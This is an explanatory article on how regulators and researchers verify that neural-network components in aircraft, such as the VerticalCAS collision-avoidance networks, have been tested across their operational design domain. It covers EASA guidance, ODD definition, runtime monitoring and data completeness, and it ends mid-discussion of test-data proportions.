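# Verifying that machine-learning components in aircraft have been tested across their whole operational design domain

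## Machine-learning components in aircraft and the rules being written for them

A machine-learning component is the part of an aircraft system that contains a trained model, usually a neural network. The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA), which approves aircraft designs for the EU, calls this part an AI/ML constituent. A neural network is a mathematical function with thousands or millions of adjustable numbers. Engineers run a training procedure that sets these numbers until the function's outputs match a collection of examples, rather than writing its logic by hand. Manufacturers want these components for tasks that are hard to program directly, such as picking out a glider in a camera image, and for tasks where a small network can replace a slower or bulkier conventional program.

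Before an aircraft may carry a machine-learning component, its maker has to convince a regulator that the component behaves safely. Much of the evidence for a trained model comes from tests on data, so it matters a great deal which conditions the tests include. In its guidance, EASA expects applicants to show that their data cover the whole operational design domain (ODD), the set of conditions for which engineers design the component. In *From High-Dimensional Spaces to Verifiable ODD Coverage for Safety-Critical AI-Based Systems* (2026), researchers at the German Aerospace Center (DLR) proposed a process for producing that evidence and tried it on VerticalCAS, a collision-avoidance system built for research. Such a process is needed because neural networks don't fit the way aviation normally checks its software.

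### How conventional airborne software gains approval

Developers of software for certified aircraft follow DO-178C, a standard published by RTCA in the US and by its counterpart EUROCAE in Europe as ED-12C. The amount of evidence they must produce depends on the software's design assurance level (DAL), which runs from A, where a failure could cause the loss of the aircraft, to E, where a failure has no effect on safety.

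Engineers write down what the software must do, break those requirements into more detailed ones, and write code to satisfy them. They record how the requirements, code and tests are linked, so that an auditor can trace any piece of code to its requirement and any requirement to its tests. Military Aerospace's *What it will take to certify AI for commercial aviation*, an overview from July 2026, describes this traceability as part of the foundation of software certification. Testing covers normal operation as well as equipment failures, invalid inputs and degraded sensor data.

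Engineers then check the tests themselves by running those they wrote from the requirements and recording which parts of the code execute, a measure known as structural coverage. At DAL C, every statement must execute at least once. At DAL B, every decision must also come out both true and false. At DAL A, engineers must also show that each condition in a decision can change the outcome on its own.

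Suppose a program sounds a horn if the aircraft is below 1,000 feet and its landing gear is up. One test, with the aircraft low and the gear up, executes the instruction that sounds the horn. Adding a second test in which the horn stays silent covers both outcomes of the decision. DAL A requires three tests: low with the gear up, low with the gear down, and high with the gear up.

If a stretch of code never runs during testing, the engineers may have forgotten a test, the requirements may have a gap, or the code may contain a function that nobody asked for. Programmers tend to put separate behaviours into separate branches of the code, so a branch that never runs is a fair sign of an untested behaviour.

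### VerticalCAS, a collision-avoidance system for research

Collision-avoidance equipment on airliners warns the crew when another aircraft comes dangerously close and tells them to climb or descend. In ACAS X, the newest family of these systems, the equipment looks up a table, computed in advance, that scores each possible advisory in each of a very large number of encounter situations. The version for large crewed aircraft, ACAS Xa, issues vertical advisories and has become an international standard. Certified avionics have little memory for such large tables, so researchers have suggested training neural networks to reproduce them in far less space.

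Julian and Kochenderfer (2019) released VerticalCAS as open-source code because some of the ACAS X systems were still under development and not publicly available. Their paper, *Guaranteeing Safety for Neural Network-Based Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems*, describes it as a notional example inspired by an early version of ACAS Xa. *Generating Probabilistic Safety Guarantees for Neural Network Controllers* (Katz, Julian and colleagues, 2021) calls the networks in its own study only "loosely inspired" by ACAS X. Results on VerticalCAS are therefore about a research model, not equipment on airliners.

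The system advises one aircraft, the ownship, about one other aircraft, the intruder. Its purpose is to prevent a near mid-air collision (NMAC), which Julian and Kochenderfer define as separation of less than 100 feet vertically and 500 feet horizontally. Five variables describe an encounter:

| Variable | Range | Values in the score table |
|---|---|---|
| Altitude of the intruder relative to the ownship (h) | −8,000 to 8,000 ft | 65 |
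| Vertical rate of the ownship | −6,000 to 6,000 ft/min | 39 |
| Vertical rate of the intruder | −6,000 to 6,000 ft/min | 39 |
| Time to closest approach (τ) | 0 to 40 s | 41 |
| Previous advisory | nine advisories | 9 |

The time to closest approach, τ, represents the whole horizontal geometry. Julian and Kochenderfer define τ more precisely as the time until the two aircraft lose horizontal separation. When τ reaches zero, the aircraft must be at least 100 feet apart vertically.

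The system issues one of nine advisories every second. "Clear of conflict" places no restriction on the pilot. "Do not climb" and "do not descend" each rule out one direction. The other six tell the pilot to climb or descend at 1,500 feet per minute or more, to strengthen an existing climb or descent to that rate, or to strengthen it to 2,500 feet per minute. The system takes its previous advisory as an input so that it can choose consistently from one second to the next.

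Julian and Kochenderfer built the score table by modelling the encounter as a Markov decision process, in which the next state depends, with some randomness, only on the present state and the action taken. In their model, each aircraft's acceleration takes its mean value with probability 0.5 and each extreme of its allowed range with probability 0.25. A reward function encourages safe separation and discourages needless alerts, reversals of direction and manoeuvres that take the ownship through the intruder's altitude. Solving the model gives a score for every advisory in every state. The five variables combine to about 36 million states, and with nine scores per state the table takes up 1.22 GB.

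The networks then learn to approximate the scores, and the system issues the advisory with the best score. Only some errors change which advisory that is, so Julian and Kochenderfer weighted the errors instead of treating them all alike. In training, the penalty for undervaluing the best advisory is at least 320 times the penalty for a harmless error of the same size.

Julian and Kochenderfer trained nine networks, one for each previous advisory. The previous advisory selects which network runs, so a test with "clear of conflict" as the previous advisory runs only one network and gives no direct evidence about the other eight. They also dropped the intruder's vertical rate from the networks in this study, because their safety analysis dealt with intruders in level flight. Each network has three inputs: relative altitude, the ownship's vertical rate and τ.

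The nine networks together occupy 103 KB and reproduce the table's advisory 94.9% of the time. Part of the saving comes from dropping the intruder's vertical rate, which the table still includes. Without that variable, the table would shrink by a factor of 39 to about 32 MB, still some 300 times the size of the networks. The agreement rate does not show whether the other 5.1% of cases lie far from any danger or a few seconds before a collision.

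### Why one test can execute all of a network's code

Each VerticalCAS network has five hidden layers of 25 units. A hidden layer takes the list of numbers x from the layer before and computes

max(0, Wx + b)

where W is a grid of trained weights, b is a list of trained offsets, and the maximum replaces every negative result with zero. The program that does this is a short loop of multiplications, additions and one comparison. Any encounter at all makes every line of it run. The comparison with zero is the only decision that depends on the encounter, and with 125 hidden units in a single pass, some results will almost always be positive and others negative. One test will then have exercised the decision both ways. Since the decision contains only one condition, that test meets the DAL A criterion too.

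Bezzecchi, Fabre and Cofer also write in *Finding Common Ground for Airborne Machine Learning Certification* that, for neural networks in general, a single test case can give 100% coverage. The three work for Leonardo Helicopters, Airbus Helicopters and Collins Aerospace, companies that would have to supply such evidence.

The 2,934 trained parameters in each VerticalCAS network determine whether it advises a climb or a descent. Two encounters that run exactly the same lines of code can produce opposite advisories, so tests can execute every line and still miss a wrong advisory in some part of the input range. Traceability also suffers, because engineers cannot identify the weight that implements a given requirement.

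The ACAS X approach had already moved much of the behaviour out of the code and into data. Each lookup in the VerticalCAS table returns the nearest stored entry, so a reviewer with a computer can check all 36 million states. A network also gives outputs for every point between those states, and Julian and Kochenderfer warn that simulations cannot guarantee that it responds correctly everywhere, because they check only a finite number of encounters. Since testers learn so little from counting lines of code, they need another measure, and the natural candidate is the range of conditions the component will meet.

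### EASA's learning assurance and AI levels

EASA's response is learning assurance, a set of objectives that extends conventional development assurance to cover training. The applicant must show, with adequate confidence, that it has found and corrected the errors in a data-driven learning process, so that the component meets its requirements, generalises and is robust. A component generalises if it performs about as well on new data as on the data used to develop it. It is robust if it keeps performing under noise, small disturbances and abnormal conditions.

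Engineers often draw conventional development as a V. The left arm descends from system requirements to detailed design, and the right arm rises through testing, with each step checking its counterpart on the left. EASA adds a second V for the learning process, which turns the drawing into a W. The upper part still covers system design and verification. In the lower part, the applicant derives requirements for the machine-learning component, including its ODD, and then collects and prepares data to match. The applicant next plans the training, trains the model and verifies it, then converts it to run on the aircraft's hardware and verifies it again.

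The second verification is necessary because models are trained on powerful computers but run on small ones in flight. Bezzecchi and colleagues note that differences between the two environments can introduce subtle discrepancies. One of EASA's objectives therefore requires the applicant to document any conversion of the model between them and show that it has not degraded the model's behaviour.

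Coverage of the ODD belongs to the data steps of the W. EASA wants the data to be complete, with every relevant combination of conditions included, and representative, with the conditions occurring in the right proportions. *Coverage-Driven Verification for Safety-by-Design in AI-Based Collision Avoidance Systems* (2026) describes the engineering process for meeting such objectives as only loosely defined and finds no comprehensive method in the literature that satisfies both demands. Researchers are also filling in other parts of the W. *Formulating a Learning Assurance Based Framework for AI Based Systems in Aviation* (2026), for example, sets out a process for specifying the ODD and applies it to PYCASX, another collision-avoidance system that uses neural networks for compression.

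EASA also sorts AI systems by how they share work with people. EASA (2026), in a paper for aviation authorities in Asia and the Pacific, lists four levels:

- Level 0 systems automate the gathering and analysis of information, without direct interaction with a user and without any link to a decision.
- Level 1 systems assist a person in acquiring information, analysing it or deciding.
- Level 2 systems cooperate or collaborate with people and take decisions or actions automatically under human oversight.
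- Level 3 systems may operate with little or no human intervention in real time.

A system of the VerticalCAS type, which recommends a manoeuvre and leaves the flying to the pilot, fits the description of Level 1.

The AI level is separate from the DAL, which depends on how bad a failure would be. A Level 1 system can still have a high DAL if pilots rely on it in an emergency. For now, EASA intends to accept only components below DAL B, trained by supervised learning before the aircraft enters service. Bezzecchi and colleagues add that an applicant gets no reduction just because the network is a small piece of a larger system.

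### Which of the European documents bind anyone

EASA's objectives for covering the operational design domain (ODD) come from a concept paper, whose Issue 02 appeared in March 2024 and covers machine learning at Levels 1 and 2. In the foreword, EASA states that the document is not yet definitive or detailed guidance and offers it as a help in preparing approvals until formal rules exist. The DLR paper *From High-Dimensional Spaces to Verifiable ODD Coverage for Safety-Critical AI-Based Systems* is therefore too strong, as a statement of law, in saying that EASA's guidelines "mandate" a demonstration of complete ODD coverage.

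EASA can bring the concept paper into a certification project through a Certification Review Item, a document it uses to settle a point for one project. The applicant may then have to answer the paper's objectives, so the fact that they are not binding in general may make little difference to a company with an application under way.

On 10 November 2025 EASA published a draft, Notice of Proposed Amendment (NPA) 2025-07, containing detailed specifications for trustworthy AI in aviation. EASA presents it as a response to the section of the EU's Artificial Intelligence Act that sets requirements for high-risk systems, and hopes to extend the framework later to aviation domains that the Act does not cover. The draft covers systems that assist people or work cooperatively with them, according to AVweb's *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit*. Public comments closed in March 2026. As of 10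 September 2026, when AVweb reported from EASA's annual AI conference in Cologne, the agency had not published its responses or a second proposal, which will apply the general framework to individual aviation domains.

EASA released Proposed Issue 03 of the concept paper on 3 June 2026 and took comments until 12 August. The new issue extends the guidance to Level 3 and adds reinforcement learning, in which a system learns by trial and reward, and symbolic AI, which works with explicit rules and knowledge. EASA (2026) describes it as the last concept paper planned under its current AI roadmap. It is still a proposal, so it has even less formal standing than Issue 02.

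### Industry standards and the American approach

The industry has been trying to write a machine-learning counterpart to DO-178C, an industry standard that regulators accept. A joint committee of EUROCAE and the US engineering society SAE, known as WG-114 in Europe and G-34 in America, is responsible for the new process standard, numbered ED-324 and ARP6983. An earlier report from the committee concluded that traditional assurance methods are not sufficient on their own for machine learning. The committee was still working on the standard when EASA issued the concept paper in 2024, and EASA planned to complete its own list of acceptable methods based partly on that standard. In 2025, Bezzecchi and colleagues still described the industry's standards as under development.

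The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) starts from individual applications and intends to generalise afterwards, whereas EASA writes general objectives before receiving applications. In its 2024 roadmap for AI safety assurance, the FAA tells applicants to use existing processes except where these are clearly inadequate, and it favours starting with low-criticality functions. It distinguishes "learned" systems, which stay fixed after training, from "learning" systems, which continue to change in service, and will initially approve only learned systems.

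Where existing methods do not fit, the FAA and the applicant agree on a substitute in an issue paper for that project. Collins Aerospace went through this with a small neural network that recommends a cruise altitude to the pilot. The company chose this function because the stakes were low (DAL D, with a pilot who can ignore the advice). Collins submitted descriptions of the network, its ODD, and its training data and procedure, along with test results. The FAA then approved an issue paper recording how this evidence could satisfy its requirements. The ODD has thus entered American practice too, through one company's submission rather than a published list of objectives.

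### The first certifications

For some years, a traffic detector seemed likely to be the first machine-learning component certified for aircraft. Daedalean, a Swiss company, developed PilotEye, which uses neural networks to search camera images for aircraft and other hazards that do not broadcast their position. AIN (2025), an aviation news service, reported in June 2025 that the company was seeking DAL C approval from the FAA and EASA together, had completed two of four audits, and expected certification by the end of that year. That autumn, AOPA's *Daedalean PilotEye*, an article from the American pilots' association, still reported two audits passed and noted that no regulator had yet certified any safety-critical AI for civil aviation. According to CAPA's *EASA opens consultation on artificial intelligence concept paper*, EASA's AI programme manager, Guillaume Soudain, said an AI-based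 traffic-detection system might gain certification early in 2026. These forecasts do not show that a detector has been approved.

A different function, runway overrun awareness and alerting, seems to have been approved first. Such a system warns the crew during landing if the aircraft is likely to run off the end of the runway. *EASA Closes In On First AI System Certifications* (Dubois) had named these systems as a probable first application in Europe, ahead of traffic detection. On 29 December 2025 Brazil's aviation authority, ANAC, announced that it had approved one for an Embraer aircraft. At the same time, ANAC (2025) issued a special condition, which is an additional requirement for a feature that existing rules do not address, covering the use of AI in aircraft, including neural networks and machine learning.

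EASA then approved the runway overrun system on Embraer's E2 airliner in July 2026 (AIN, *Runway Overrun System Approved for Embraer’s E2 Airliner by EASA*, 2026). This is very probably the system that ANAC had approved, but AIN mentions only "predictive algorithms", not a neural network. ANAC's approval is firmer evidence that a regulator has certified a machine-learning component for an airliner, because ANAC itself tied it to a new rule on AI.

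## Defining the operational design domain and staying inside it

An applicant cannot show that tests cover every relevant condition until it has specified those conditions. Under EASA's 2024 concept paper, *Guidance for Level 1 & 2 machine learning applications*, the applicant first describes the conditions for the whole system, known as the operational domain (OD), and then refines them into the operational design domain (ODD) of the machine-learning component.

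### From the operational domain to the ODD

The operational domain (OD) is the set of operating conditions for which engineers design the whole AI-based system. Objective CO-04 requires the applicant to write a concept of operations (ConOps) and define the OD in it, including geography, weather and the aircraft's operating limits. The ConOps describes, from the users' point of view, who will use the system, for which tasks and in what situations.

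The ODD is the corresponding set of conditions for the component. Under EASA's definition, it consists of operating parameters, a range and a distribution for each one, and any dependencies between them. The distribution specifies how often each value should occur. Two parameters are dependent when the allowed range of one changes with the value of the other. Objective DA-03 requires the applicant to define the ODD parameters and, where applicable, trace them to the corresponding parameters in the OD.

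An ODD can be narrower than the OD, for example when a component works only in good weather and the rest of the system handles worse conditions. It can also contain parameters that matter only to the component, such as a camera's contrast or the blur caused by vibration. Occasionally a range is wider than in the OD because training on a broader range improves the model. Under objective DA-07, the parameters, ranges and dependencies are reviewed by experts in the affected system and in the component's development.

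Carmakers use "ODD" for the conditions of the whole vehicle, which EASA would call an OD. *Data-centric Operational Design Domain Characterization for Machine Learning-based Aeronautical Products* (Kaakai, Adibhatla and colleagues, 2023) instead applies the term to the part of the OD that engineers allocate to a lower layer of the design. The component and the model inside it then have separate ODDs. The model's is often smaller, and conventional software handles the remaining conditions. The paper came out of the joint EUROCAE and SAE committee that is writing the industry standard.

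### Flight envelopes and training data

A flight envelope is the set of altitude and airspeed combinations at which an aircraft may fly. It forms part of the aircraft's OD, but a component's ODD can leave out most of the envelope and include conditions that no envelope contains. The ODD that DLR researchers wrote for VCAS, the vertical component of PYCASX, includes the relative altitude of the other aircraft and the pilot's reaction time. An aircraft can therefore be well inside its envelope and outside the ODD of a component on board. Flying outside the envelope is usually dangerous in itself, whereas outside the ODD there is no longer evidence that the component works, and an accident may or may not follow.

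The ODD is a specification, and the training data are a sample that engineers collect to match it. The data can omit parts of the ODD and include cases outside it. The score table used to train the original VerticalCAS networks extends to 40 seconds before closest approach and to vertical rates of 6,000 feet per minute. DLR's ODD for VCAS extends to 60 seconds but only to 5,000 feet per minute. If the original networks were used in a system with that ODD, their training would not cover encounters between 40 and 60 seconds before closest approach, and their training data above 5,000 feet per minute would lie outside the ODD.

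Training datasets can include data from outside the operational design domain (ODD). In *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning*, Dario, Chenevier and colleagues (2026) checked a public set of 12,212 training images for runway detection against the ODD for that task. Only 7,868 (64%) were inside it, and the team removed the rest before training.

### Deriving an ODD from the system's intended use

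The DLR researchers derived the VCAS ODD from the top down, following the process in *Formulating a Learning Assurance Based Framework for AI Based Systems in Aviation*. Their ConOps describes a last-resort collision warning for aircraft en route in Class C airspace, with both aircraft broadcasting their positions. Using a technique from the car industry, they divided this environment into six layers and listed the attributes in each. They took the ranges for these attributes from the ConOps and existing standards. The resulting OD includes altitudes from 10,000 to 66,000 feet and excludes adverse weather.

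For each attribute in the OD, the team then asked whether it matters to the vertical component. They replaced latitude, longitude and absolute altitude with relative altitude, because a vertical conflict looks the same at any height. The range of relative altitude follows from other entries. If two aircraft approach each other vertically at 5,000 feet per minute each, they close 10,000 feet in 60 seconds, so relative altitude runs from −10,000 to 10,000 feet. The finished ODD is a table of 16 attributes.

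This format has two weaknesses that matter for coverage. It cannot express a range that depends on another parameter, so the table gives only the union of all the allowed values. The team also left the distribution column empty for every attribute that varies, because nobody had yet collected the data needed to fill it. EASA's definition of an ODD includes distributions, so an applicant working from the top down cannot finish the ODD until data collection is under way.

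### Categories of data

Kaakai and colleagues describe the ODD in terms of the data that a component may encounter. Their example is a component used during take-off, whose ODD runs from Mach 0 to Mach 0.4 (Mach number is airspeed divided by the local speed of sound) and from 1,300 feet below sea level to 15,000 feet above. There are too few data from below sea level to train a model, so the model's own ODD begins at 0 feet.

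| Category | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Nominal | In the interior of the ODD | Mach 0.225 at 14,000 ft |
| Edge case | One parameter at its limit | Mach 0.1 at 0 ft, for the model |
| Feasible corner case | Several parameters at their limits, inside the ODD | Mach 0.4 at −1,300 ft, for the component |
| Infeasible corner case | Several parameters at their limits, outside the ODD | Mach 0 at 15,000 ft, where no runway exists |
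| Outlier | Outside the ODD | Mach 0.35 at 20,000 ft |
| Inlier | Inside the ODD only because of a data error | The same point with its altitude wrongly scaled to 2,000 ft |
| Novelty | Inside the ODD as written, but outside it if engineers had listed a parameter they missed | Mach 0.3 at 14,000 ft in unusually warm air |

A point's category depends on whether it is judged against the component's ODD or the model's. Mach 0.4 at −1,300 feet is a corner case for the component and an outlier for the model, so the component must accept that input and send it to something other than the model. The model must perform correctly on nominal data, edge cases and feasible corner cases. Engineers must keep outliers, inliers and novelties out of its training data.

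EASA uses some of the same terms differently. Its glossary defines an edge case as one in which a single parameter has a rare value, and a corner case as one in which at least two do. Mach 0 is an edge case for Kaakai and colleagues, but not for EASA, because every take-off starts at Mach 0 and the value is therefore not rare. A rare value in the middle of a range is an edge case only for EASA. An applicant who reports having tested all the edge cases therefore needs to state which definition they used.

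### Deriving an ODD from recorded data

When nobody can write down how the parameters depend on each other, engineers can try to infer the ODD from data. Christensen, Köster and colleagues (2026), in *Defining Operational Conditions for Safety-Critical AI-Based Systems from Data*, start from a set of observed operating conditions, each of which counts as a point inside the ODD. Around each point they place a bell-shaped function α<sub>i</sub>(x), which equals 1 at the point itself and falls towards 0 with distance. They combine the N functions into a single score for any condition x:

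α(x) = 1 − (1 − α<sub>1</sub>(x)) × (1 − α<sub>2</sub>(x)) × … × (1 − α<sub>N</sub>(x))

If two neighbouring points each contribute 0.5, the score is 1 − 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.75. The condition x belongs to the ODD if its score reaches a threshold ζ. Points with close neighbours get wide functions and isolated points get narrow ones, so the region extends less far where data are sparse. To set ζ, the researchers hold back some records and choose the value that leaves an agreed share of them, such as 10%, outside the ODD. If engineers also have examples from outside the ODD, the algorithm narrows the nearby functions until each example scores below a lower limit.

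The team tested the method on VCAS, whose ODD they already knew. They built a region from 622,110 observed states and checked it with a million new points. More than 99% of the points that the method accepted belonged to the known ODD, compared with 79% if it had accepted everything. But at the threshold for a 10% exclusion rate, it accepted only 59% of the points that belonged. For the horizontal system, HCAS, it accepted 46%. The observed states didn't cover large parts of the known ODD, so the method left those parts out.

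A region that errs in this direction suits a monitor, which should be cautious, but is less suitable as the specification against which an applicant measures coverage. If engineers derive the ODD from a data set, the same data set will cover it almost by construction. Christensen and colleagues caution that the region reflects where operational data are dense, not which conditions are safe, so a dangerous condition that appears in the records stays inside it. The method can also discover dependencies between recorded parameters but cannot identify a parameter that nobody recorded. It is unclear whether EASA would accept an ODD built from data, and the DLR team behind the top-down framework assumed that it would not.

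### Parameters missing from the ODD

Testers cannot detect a missing parameter from the coverage figure, because they compute coverage only over the parameters in the ODD. If icing is not among them, otherwise identical tests in clear air and in icing count as the same condition, and testers can reach 100% coverage without a single test in icing.

In Kaakai and colleagues' example of a novelty, engineers describe take-off by altitude and Mach number but leave out air temperature. In warmer air the speed of sound is higher, so the same airspeed gives a lower Mach number. The model receives a value that looks ordinary and responds as if the aircraft were flying more slowly. In their numbers, Mach 0.3 is treated like Mach 0.225. This exaggerates the effect, since air 30 °C warmer than standard lowers the Mach number at 14,000 feet by only about 5%. Even so, no count of altitudes and Mach numbers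 would reveal the error.

The VCAS ODD makes similar assumptions. It sets the pilot's reaction time to zero, in line with earlier research, and assumes that GPS has no error. If a pilot in level flight waits five seconds before following an advisory to climb at 1,500 feet per minute (25 feet per second), the aircraft will end up about 125 feet lower than the model predicts, which exceeds the 100-foot vertical threshold for a near mid-air collision. The table lists reaction time, so a reviewer can object to the zero, but it omits delay in the position reports. An intruder climbing at 5,000 feet per minute moves 83 feet each second, so a report two seconds old puts it 167 feet below its true altitude, while the network's inputs still look normal.

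An ODD can exclude a condition it does not list by limiting one of that condition's effects. The VCAS ODD requires an ownship that can climb or descend at 2,000 feet per minute or more, so ice that reduces its climb below that rate takes the aircraft out of the ODD, even though the table does not list icing. This protects the aircraft only if some onboard system can measure its climb capability, and the table gives no source for that value. The requirement would also miss ice that blocks a sensor without affecting the climb.

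A hazard analysis can find parameters missing from an ODD, but the result depends heavily on who does it, and the parameters it finds may still go untested. Engineers work through the ways a function could fail, trace each failure to the conditions that could cause it, and add those conditions to the ODD. The DLR team did something comparable by modelling an encounter between two aircraft, and so identified pilot reaction time as a parameter. They then fixed it at zero, so they did not test it. MLEAP, a research consortium whose work EASA expected to use in refining its guidance, defined an ODD for a horizontal collision-avoidance system with only six parameters, about a third as many as DLR listed for HCAS. MLEAP's ODD doesn't specify the type of aircraft, so the coverage figure would be the same whether or not the data included helicopters.

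Data recorded in service can correct some omissions. Objective SA-02 requires the applicant to identify which data to record, partly to check that its assumptions about the ODD still hold. In the take-off example, heavy cargo aircraft often exceed Mach 0.4, and engineers would see this in flight records and raise the limit to 0.5. But Mach number was already a listed parameter. Engineers would find an unlisted one only if the aircraft happened to record it, or if someone investigated errors that the listed parameters could not explain. These data are also available only after the component enters service, and a rare condition may take years to appear.

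The remaining option is to detect novel conditions as they occur. Kaakai and colleagues doubt that this is possible in general, because engineers who could detect a condition in flight would already have made it a parameter. Their argument is strongest for a component like VerticalCAS, which receives only a few numbers about the encounter that may not reflect an omitted condition. A camera image contains more information. Dario and colleagues added artificial fog, blur and noise to runway images without changing the aircraft's recorded position and attitude. A monitor that checks only position and attitude cannot detect the fog, but one that examines the image might. If the inputs don't reflect the condition, a monitor can at best detect its consequences, such as an output outside its plausible range.

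### Monitoring in flight

Tests inside the ODD are evidence about the component only while the aircraft stays inside it. Objective EXP-05 therefore requires a system that can monitor whether its inputs are within the ODD, in both range and distribution. Other objectives require monitoring the outputs and the component's confidence in them, and recording the results. *From Operational Design Domain to Runtime Monitoring of AI-based Aviation Systems* (Torens, Gupta and colleagues, 2024 conference paper) connects the ODD to this kind of monitoring for air taxis and unmanned aircraft. Torens (2025) lists typical ODD parameters: an altitude range, lighting, rain, snow or fog, a geofence (a virtual boundary on the map) and permitted hours of operation.

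EASA expects that comparing inputs with their limits will be relatively simple for components with few inputs. Checking distributions is harder, because engineers cannot tell from a single in-range encounter whether encounters in general have become different from those they assumed. That requires records from many flights, which EASA also wants applicants to use for detecting drift.

Range checks also miss forbidden combinations. In the take-off example, Mach 0 and 15,000 feet are each in range, but the ODD excludes the two together. Similarly, an aircraft can fly slowly near the ground and fast at high altitude, but would stall if it flew slowly at high altitude. Checking each parameter separately accepts everything in a rectangular box, but the real ODD may have missing corners or holes inside. A tighter boundary can still have the wrong shape. Christensen and colleagues removed a region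 from the VCAS domain and drew the convex hull of the remaining data, which is the smallest shape without dents or holes that contains them. The hull wrongly accepted 54.7% of the test points from the excluded region. Their own method accepted 4.2%, and 0.55% when they gave it points from the region as examples to exclude.

Inputs within the ODD can still be unlike anything in the training data. Dario and colleagues therefore put three checks in series for runway detection:

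- An ODD monitor compares the aircraft's position and attitude with the limits for a landing approach.
- An out-of-distribution monitor measures four properties of the image (brightness, saturation, entropy and the amount of edges) and rejects values at the extremes of the training data. It tests each property separately, so an odd combination of ordinary values gets through.
- After the model has run, another monitor compares its internal values with those that accompanied correct detections in training. This targets errors on inputs that looked normal.

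The team scores such monitors by the share of dangerous images they reject, the share they let through, and the share of safe images they reject. The last measure matters because a monitor that rejects too many safe images leaves the crew without the function.

When a monitor trips, the response depends on which boundary the aircraft has crossed. If the input is outside the ODD but inside the OD, EASA expects the component to keep delivering the intended behaviour by other means. In the take-off example, a conventional routine could take over at an airport below sea level. Outside the OD, the system cannot perform its function, and EASA expects alerts and procedures that keep the operation safe. *Certification Aspects of Runtime Assurance for Urban Air Mobility* (Torens, Nagarajan and colleagues) describes a more active arrangement, in which a monitor detects unsafe behaviour and switches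 to a recovery function that returns the aircraft to a safe state.

If VerticalCAS stopped issuing advisories when it left its ODD, the pilot could take the silence for "clear of conflict", so the system would have to announce that it was unavailable. In an encounter that lasts 40 seconds, an announcement at that moment may come too late. *Runtime Monitors for Operational Design Domains of Black-Box ML-Models* addresses this problem with monitors that learn to predict, from a sequence of observations, whether a system is about to leave its ODD. Such a monitor is itself a learned model, so its developers would have to show under which conditions its predictions hold.

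## Completeness and representativeness of test data

Once engineers have defined the ODD, they need to show that their test data are complete and representative. The data are complete if they include every relevant combination of ODD conditions, which gives testers a chance of finding a failure wherever in the ODD it occurs. They are representative if the conditions occur in the proportions expected in operation or prescribed by the ODD. Testers can then estimate how often the component will fail in service, because the tests contain the same mix of easy and hard cases as real flights.

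### What EASA's guidance asks for

EASA's 2024 concept paper covers data in several objectives, each with "anticipated means of compliance", or suggested ways of meeting it. Under DA-04, the applicant writes quality requirements for all data used in training, testing and verification, including requirements for completeness and representativeness. Under DM-07, the applicant checks the data against these requirements. DM-08 calls for a final check of the data sets and the ODD, including whether the test data cover the whole ODD with the "necessary level" of completeness and representativeness.

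To assess completeness, EASA suggests dividing the input space into hypercubes and counting the data points in each. A hypercube, or bin combination, is a box with one dimension per parameter. For VerticalCAS, one box might contain relative altitudes from 0 to 500 feet, climb rates from 0 to 500 feet per minute and times to closest approach (τ) from 10 to 15 seconds. EASA does not set the size of the boxes, and it warns that applicants will have to assess completeness case by case, with several methods and usually a lot of expert judgement.

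To check representativeness, the applicant verifies that the data are an independent sample from the right distribution. EASA names some standard statistical tests for simple parameters such as altitude or time of day. It also advises applicants to decide what they require of a test before choosing one, so that they don't just pick a test that their existing data pass.

The text does not require a performance test in every combination of conditions. Under LM-16, the applicant should confirm that verification of the trained model is complete. According to its means of compliance, performance tests should cover all pairs of ODD parameters, while stability tests, which check whether small disturbances such as sensor noise change the output, should cover the whole ODD. Covering all pairs takes far fewer tests than covering all combinations. Three parameters with ten bins each have 1,000 bin combinations,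 but 100 well-chosen tests can include every pair of bins from different parameters. DM-08 refers to the whole ODD, and an assessor could read it more strictly, although "necessary level" is open to interpretation. The DLR process in *From High-Dimensional Spaces to Verifiable ODD Coverage for Safety-Critical AI-Based Systems* follows the stricter reading and tests every bin combination in the reduced grid.

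None of these objectives specifies a minimum number of points per box or a maximum departure from the right distribution. The applicant proposes these limits, and EASA expects that they could be stricter for components with a higher assurance level. This flexibility is sensible because the same guidance has to cover both a network with three numerical inputs and one that processes camera images, but it means an applicant cannot know in advance how much data will be enough.

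EASA's two newer drafts don't settle that question. NPA 2025-07 proposes detailed specifications with "acceptable means of compliance", as its full title in the Czech CAA's *Uveřejnění EASA NPA 2025-07* (2025) shows. Applicants who follow an acceptable means of compliance can normally count on EASA's agreement, but the anticipated means in the concept paper don't give them that assurance. The draft responds to a section of the EU's AI Act in which Article 10 requires data sets to be sufficiently representative and, as far as possible, complete for their intended purpose, but gives no number either.

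Proposed Issue 03 of the concept paper renumbers the objectives. *On the Applicability of Safety Nets* (2026), a paper on certifying networks by checking every point of a discretised input space, maps some of the old numbers to the new ones. The completeness checks in LM-16 and its counterpart for the finished component, IMP-12, move to SUR-DA-14 and SURK-DA-15. The letters S, U, R and K probably stand for supervised, unsupervised and reinforcement learning and knowledge-based AI. If so, the checks would no longer apply only to components trained on data.

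### Why neither property implies the other

Suppose engineers test a VerticalCAS network on encounters that begin 40 seconds before closest approach, with the intruder in level flight. The ownship's vertical rate ranges from −3,000 to 3,000 feet per minute and the intruder's relative altitude from −2,000 to 2,000 feet. The engineers divide each range into ten bins and want to spread the tests evenly over both. To make every encounter dangerous, they start each one on an exact collision course. An ownship climbing at 3,000 feet per minute (50 feet per second) therefore always starts with the intruder 2,000 feet above it.

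If the engineers run 1,000 tests with evenly spread vertical rates, each of the 10 rate bins and 10 altitude bins contains 100 tests, which is exactly the distribution they wanted for each parameter. But the rate determines the altitude, so the tests fill only 10 of the 100 combinations of rate and altitude bins. The other 90 include nearly all the encounters in which the aircraft would have passed each other safely. If the network issued an advisory to climb into the intruder's path in one of those encounters, no test would reveal it.

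If representativeness applies to combinations of parameters as well as to each one alone, these data are not representative, because the engineers wanted the two parameters to vary independently. But even an unbiased sample can be incomplete. If a bin combination occurs in one encounter out of 100,000, a random sample of 10,000 encounters has about a 90% chance of missing it.

Complete data can also be unrepresentative. A test set with one test in each of the 100 bin combinations is complete. But if 95% of real encounters fall in 20 of those combinations, only a fifth of the tests cover those 20, and the average result is a poor estimate of performance in service.

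### Adding rare cases distorts the proportions

Engineers can add tests for rare combinations, but each added test moves the data away from the operational proportions. For example, a test set might contain 10,000 encounters in operational proportions, where 20 rare bin combinations together account for less than 0.2% of operation. To test these combinations properly, the engineers add 200 encounters for each, 4,000 in total. The rare combinations now make up about 29% of the data. If the network gives a wrong advisory in 5% of the rare cases and 0.1% of the others, the error rate over all the tests is 1.5%, whereas the rate in service would be about 0.11%.

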